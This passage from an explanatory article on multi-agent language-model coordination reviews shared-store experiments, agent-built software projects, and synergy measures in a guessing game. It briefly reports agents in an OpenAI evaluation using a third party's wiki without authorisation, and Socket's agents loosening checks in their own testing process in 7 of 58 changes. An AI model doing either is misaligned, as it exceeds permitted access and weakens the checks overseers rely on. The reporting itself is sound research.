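The prompt also contained the ordinary advice to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the team removed it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions of the system. Every agent that needed a partner's number looked in the store at the start, when it was empty. With the advice, 99 of 100 such agents in the original system looked again after their partner had written, but without it, none did. Agents also wrote entries in fewer runs without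 the advice, 28 instead of 50.

The drop from 50 to 1 applies only to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.4 mini, the number fell from 33 to 11 in the original system but did not change in the rebuilt one, where badly formatted replies spoiled many runs. With or without the advice, Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry.

### Telling coordination from accident

An agent can read another's entry by accident. In a version of the task with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 runs, yet no pair got the right answer. In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent was returning to an entry it had written itself, often under a name such as "calc", but another agent had since overwritten it. Only 2 of the 17 runs included a read of a name the reader had not written itself.

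Abrahamsson and colleagues counted reads to show that agents had access to one another's results, and used a private store as a comparison to show that this access changed what the agents did. They found no evidence that agents wrote in order to help someone else. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private, as if they were keeping notes for themselves. In the main study, only 21 of the 381 agents in a pair that read another's entry referred to another party in their recorded reasoning.

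Coordination can therefore arise from habits that serve a single worker, like those of the solitary mud wasp.

The task named both halves of the calculation, which made coordination easier because partners knew what to look for. The groups were also small and the sums short. Larger groups have coordinated outside laboratory tests, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a third party's public wiki without authorisation in 2026. However, in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) found no robust link between those agents' coordination and their documented progress.

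### Software teams without a manager

Language-model agents can coordinate through the shared records that software projects already keep. A *repository* holds the code and its history, an issue list records tasks and bugs, and programmers submit changes for others to check before *merging* them into the main version.

The simplest such trace is a lock file, which marks a job as taken. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents, with none in charge, wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Each agent claimed a job by adding a lock file to the repository. If two claimed the same job, the version-control software made the second choose another. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and their compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

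Locks worked while there were many separate faults to fix. But building the kernel was one large job, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini worked around this by having an established compiler compile a random selection of the files, which left different agents with different bugs.

The software company Cursor had reported worse results with locks a month earlier. Agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor switched to a hierarchy in which some agents plan the work and others carry it out.

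Jiang and Lysenko (2026) give fuller figures in *Instant Software Factories* for a team of agents that worked without a planner at their company, Socket. About 30 agents maintained a tool that applies security patches, coordinating only through GitHub, a website that hosts repositories and issue lists. Each agent started on a schedule, read the records there, did one limited job and stopped. Its only record of earlier runs was what was on GitHub.

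Over 15 days, the team's merged changes rose from about 2 a day to about 35. The agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues. Merged changes closed 450 of the 704 as fixed, half of them within 46 hours. On one sampled day, the agents cost about $17 per merged change, not counting automatic tests. The number of open issues climbed to 323 as agents found more faults, then fell to about 140 and levelled off as fixes caught up.

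Since the agents supply most of their own work, a high number of fixes can overstate progress. By day 17, Jiang and Lysenko also knew of 25 incorrect fixes, or 5.6% of the total. Seventeen broke another case of the same issue, and eight left part of it unfixed. Agents looking for bugs reported most of the 25 within a day. The delay before each release gave the team time to correct 14, but 7 reached users unrepaired. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only incorrect fixes that someone noticed.

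The team also needed checks on what it merged. Two changes can each pass the tests alone but fail together, for example if one renames a function that the other uses. A *merge queue* guards against this by testing each change along with those ahead of it. The queue that Socket added on day 7 rejected 29 failing changes from agents. It delayed the other changes by a median of 26 minutes, while the number of changes merged each day doubled.

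People approved almost every change, but one reviewer approved 502 without ever asking for a revision, so it is unclear how much this approval contributed. Agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic testing process, and 7 of the 58 loosened its checks. The maintainer revised the agents' instructions 16 times.

Nobody had to assign the jobs, but people still set the rules and controlled what entered the product. The study had no comparison team with a planner, and the agents' introduction coincided with other changes, so it can't show whether agents work better with or without a planner. Carlini's and Cursor's experiences suggest that this depends on how easily the work divides into separate jobs.

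### Measuring what only the whole group knows

A team of 30 agents can produce more than one agent simply because it has 30 times the labour. A test for collective intelligence must therefore compare the team with the same model working alone on the same total budget. Researchers can also look for information that the agents hold only jointly, called *synergy*.

The parity of two independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Knowing only one bit doesn't help predict the parity, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Together, the two bits determine the parity and so provide one bit of information about it. All of that information is synergy, because neither bit provides any alone.

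Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, the information that either source provides. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each source, and S is synergy. If both sources are copies of Y, all the information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if the group has synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task. This is narrower than defining emergence as a group property that no member has.

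The equation alone does not determine S. Researchers can measure the total and the information each source provides on its own, which is R + U₁ for the first source and R + U₂ for the second. That gives three equations with four unknowns, so they must define one part separately, usually redundancy.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

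Identical agents usually fail at this game. If all ten guess 24, the total is 240, and if they all guess 25, it is 250, so they can't reach 247. Seven agents guessing 25 and three guessing 24 would succeed. The agents therefore need to behave in different but complementary ways.

Riedl tested three versions of the prompt, with 200 groups each. The first gave agents plain instructions, the second gave each agent an invented personality, and the third gave agents personalities and told them to think about what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three.

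The groups' internal behaviour did differ. Agents with personalities settled more often into stable habits, such as guessing high, and those told to think about the others did so most. The guesses of three agents consistently helped to predict the group's next error only when agents were told to think about the others, and even then they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best two of the three. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better. This fits the game, in which agents must make different guesses while aiming for the same total.

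Riedl used several controls. One swapped guesses between agents within each round, which would destroy any lasting roles. Another shuffled short blocks of rounds, which breaks up longer patterns. A third removed whatever a simple programmed agent would have done, since agents that merely respond to the same feedback will also make correlated guesses.

The results depend on which control and measure are used. In one test, only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence from that test comes from pooling the groups. When Riedl divided the guesses into three categories instead of two and subtracted the programmed agent's behaviour, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy between pairs. With a simpler correction for trends over time, all the other groups showed it and these did not.

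The measure for pairs can also show synergy between agents that never interact. Suppose each of two such agents keeps repeating its own random bit. Each bit predicts half of the pair's next state, and together they predict all of it. Intuitively, each provides one bit of unique information and there is no synergy. But a common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual contributions, which is one bit here. That leaves no unique information and one bit of synergy. The definition that Riedl mainly used gives the same result. Shuffling the rounds may not correct for this, because it also disrupts each agent's own habits.

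Riedl makes clear that the game does not test whether a group does better than one agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is difficult only because the guess is split among ten agents. Synergy may show that a group's members depend on one another, but to show that the group is worth having, researchers still need to compare its performance with that of a single agent.

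### What remains of simple local rules

A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including much about how people organise teams. An agent that draws on all of this is hardly following a simple rule, although it can still act on local information. Seeley raised a milder form of this problem for real insects, which may be more complex than the models that fit their behaviour.

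A complicated agent can still behave simply in a particular situation. Two habits, writing down intermediate work and checking the store again before finishing, explain most of the results from the shared store. But removing one sentence from the prompt changed both habits in GPT-6 Astra. Such habits describe a model with a particular prompt and task, so researchers have to measure them again when any of these changes.

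Agents that share a model can also make the same choices without interacting. In one run of the store experiment, two agents with unrelated sums both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. This tendency can help agents find one another's work or cause conflicts between them. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports both effects when agents had to divide goals among themselves. When agents running Qwen2.5-VL had a conflict over goals, they agreed on how to resolve it in the first round 95.9% of the time, but they had far more conflicts than agents running Gemma 4.

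Shared mistakes are another cost. If N agents make equally large errors and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.3, 30 agents are worth about three, and no number of agents is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. The same problem could weaken a software team if agents running one model both write and review its code.

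Mixing models might make their errors less similar, but it can also make coordination harder. Abrahamsson's team cites experiments by Hayler and others in which agents coordinated well with copies of their own model and poorly with other models. Riedl and Rosas note that components that behave identically can supply only redundant information. The agents in the store experiment, however, needed each other even though they used the same model, because each had a different half of the calculation.

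If agents already share a plan from their training, they are more like Werfel's construction robots, which each carry a map of the finished structure, than like termites. Their coordination would then owe little to self-organisation in the strict sense. The private store can test this because it removes only the interaction and leaves the model and prompt unchanged. In the split calculation, the agents stopped succeeding when they could no longer share. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for a job such as organising a software project, where models have many human examples to draw on.
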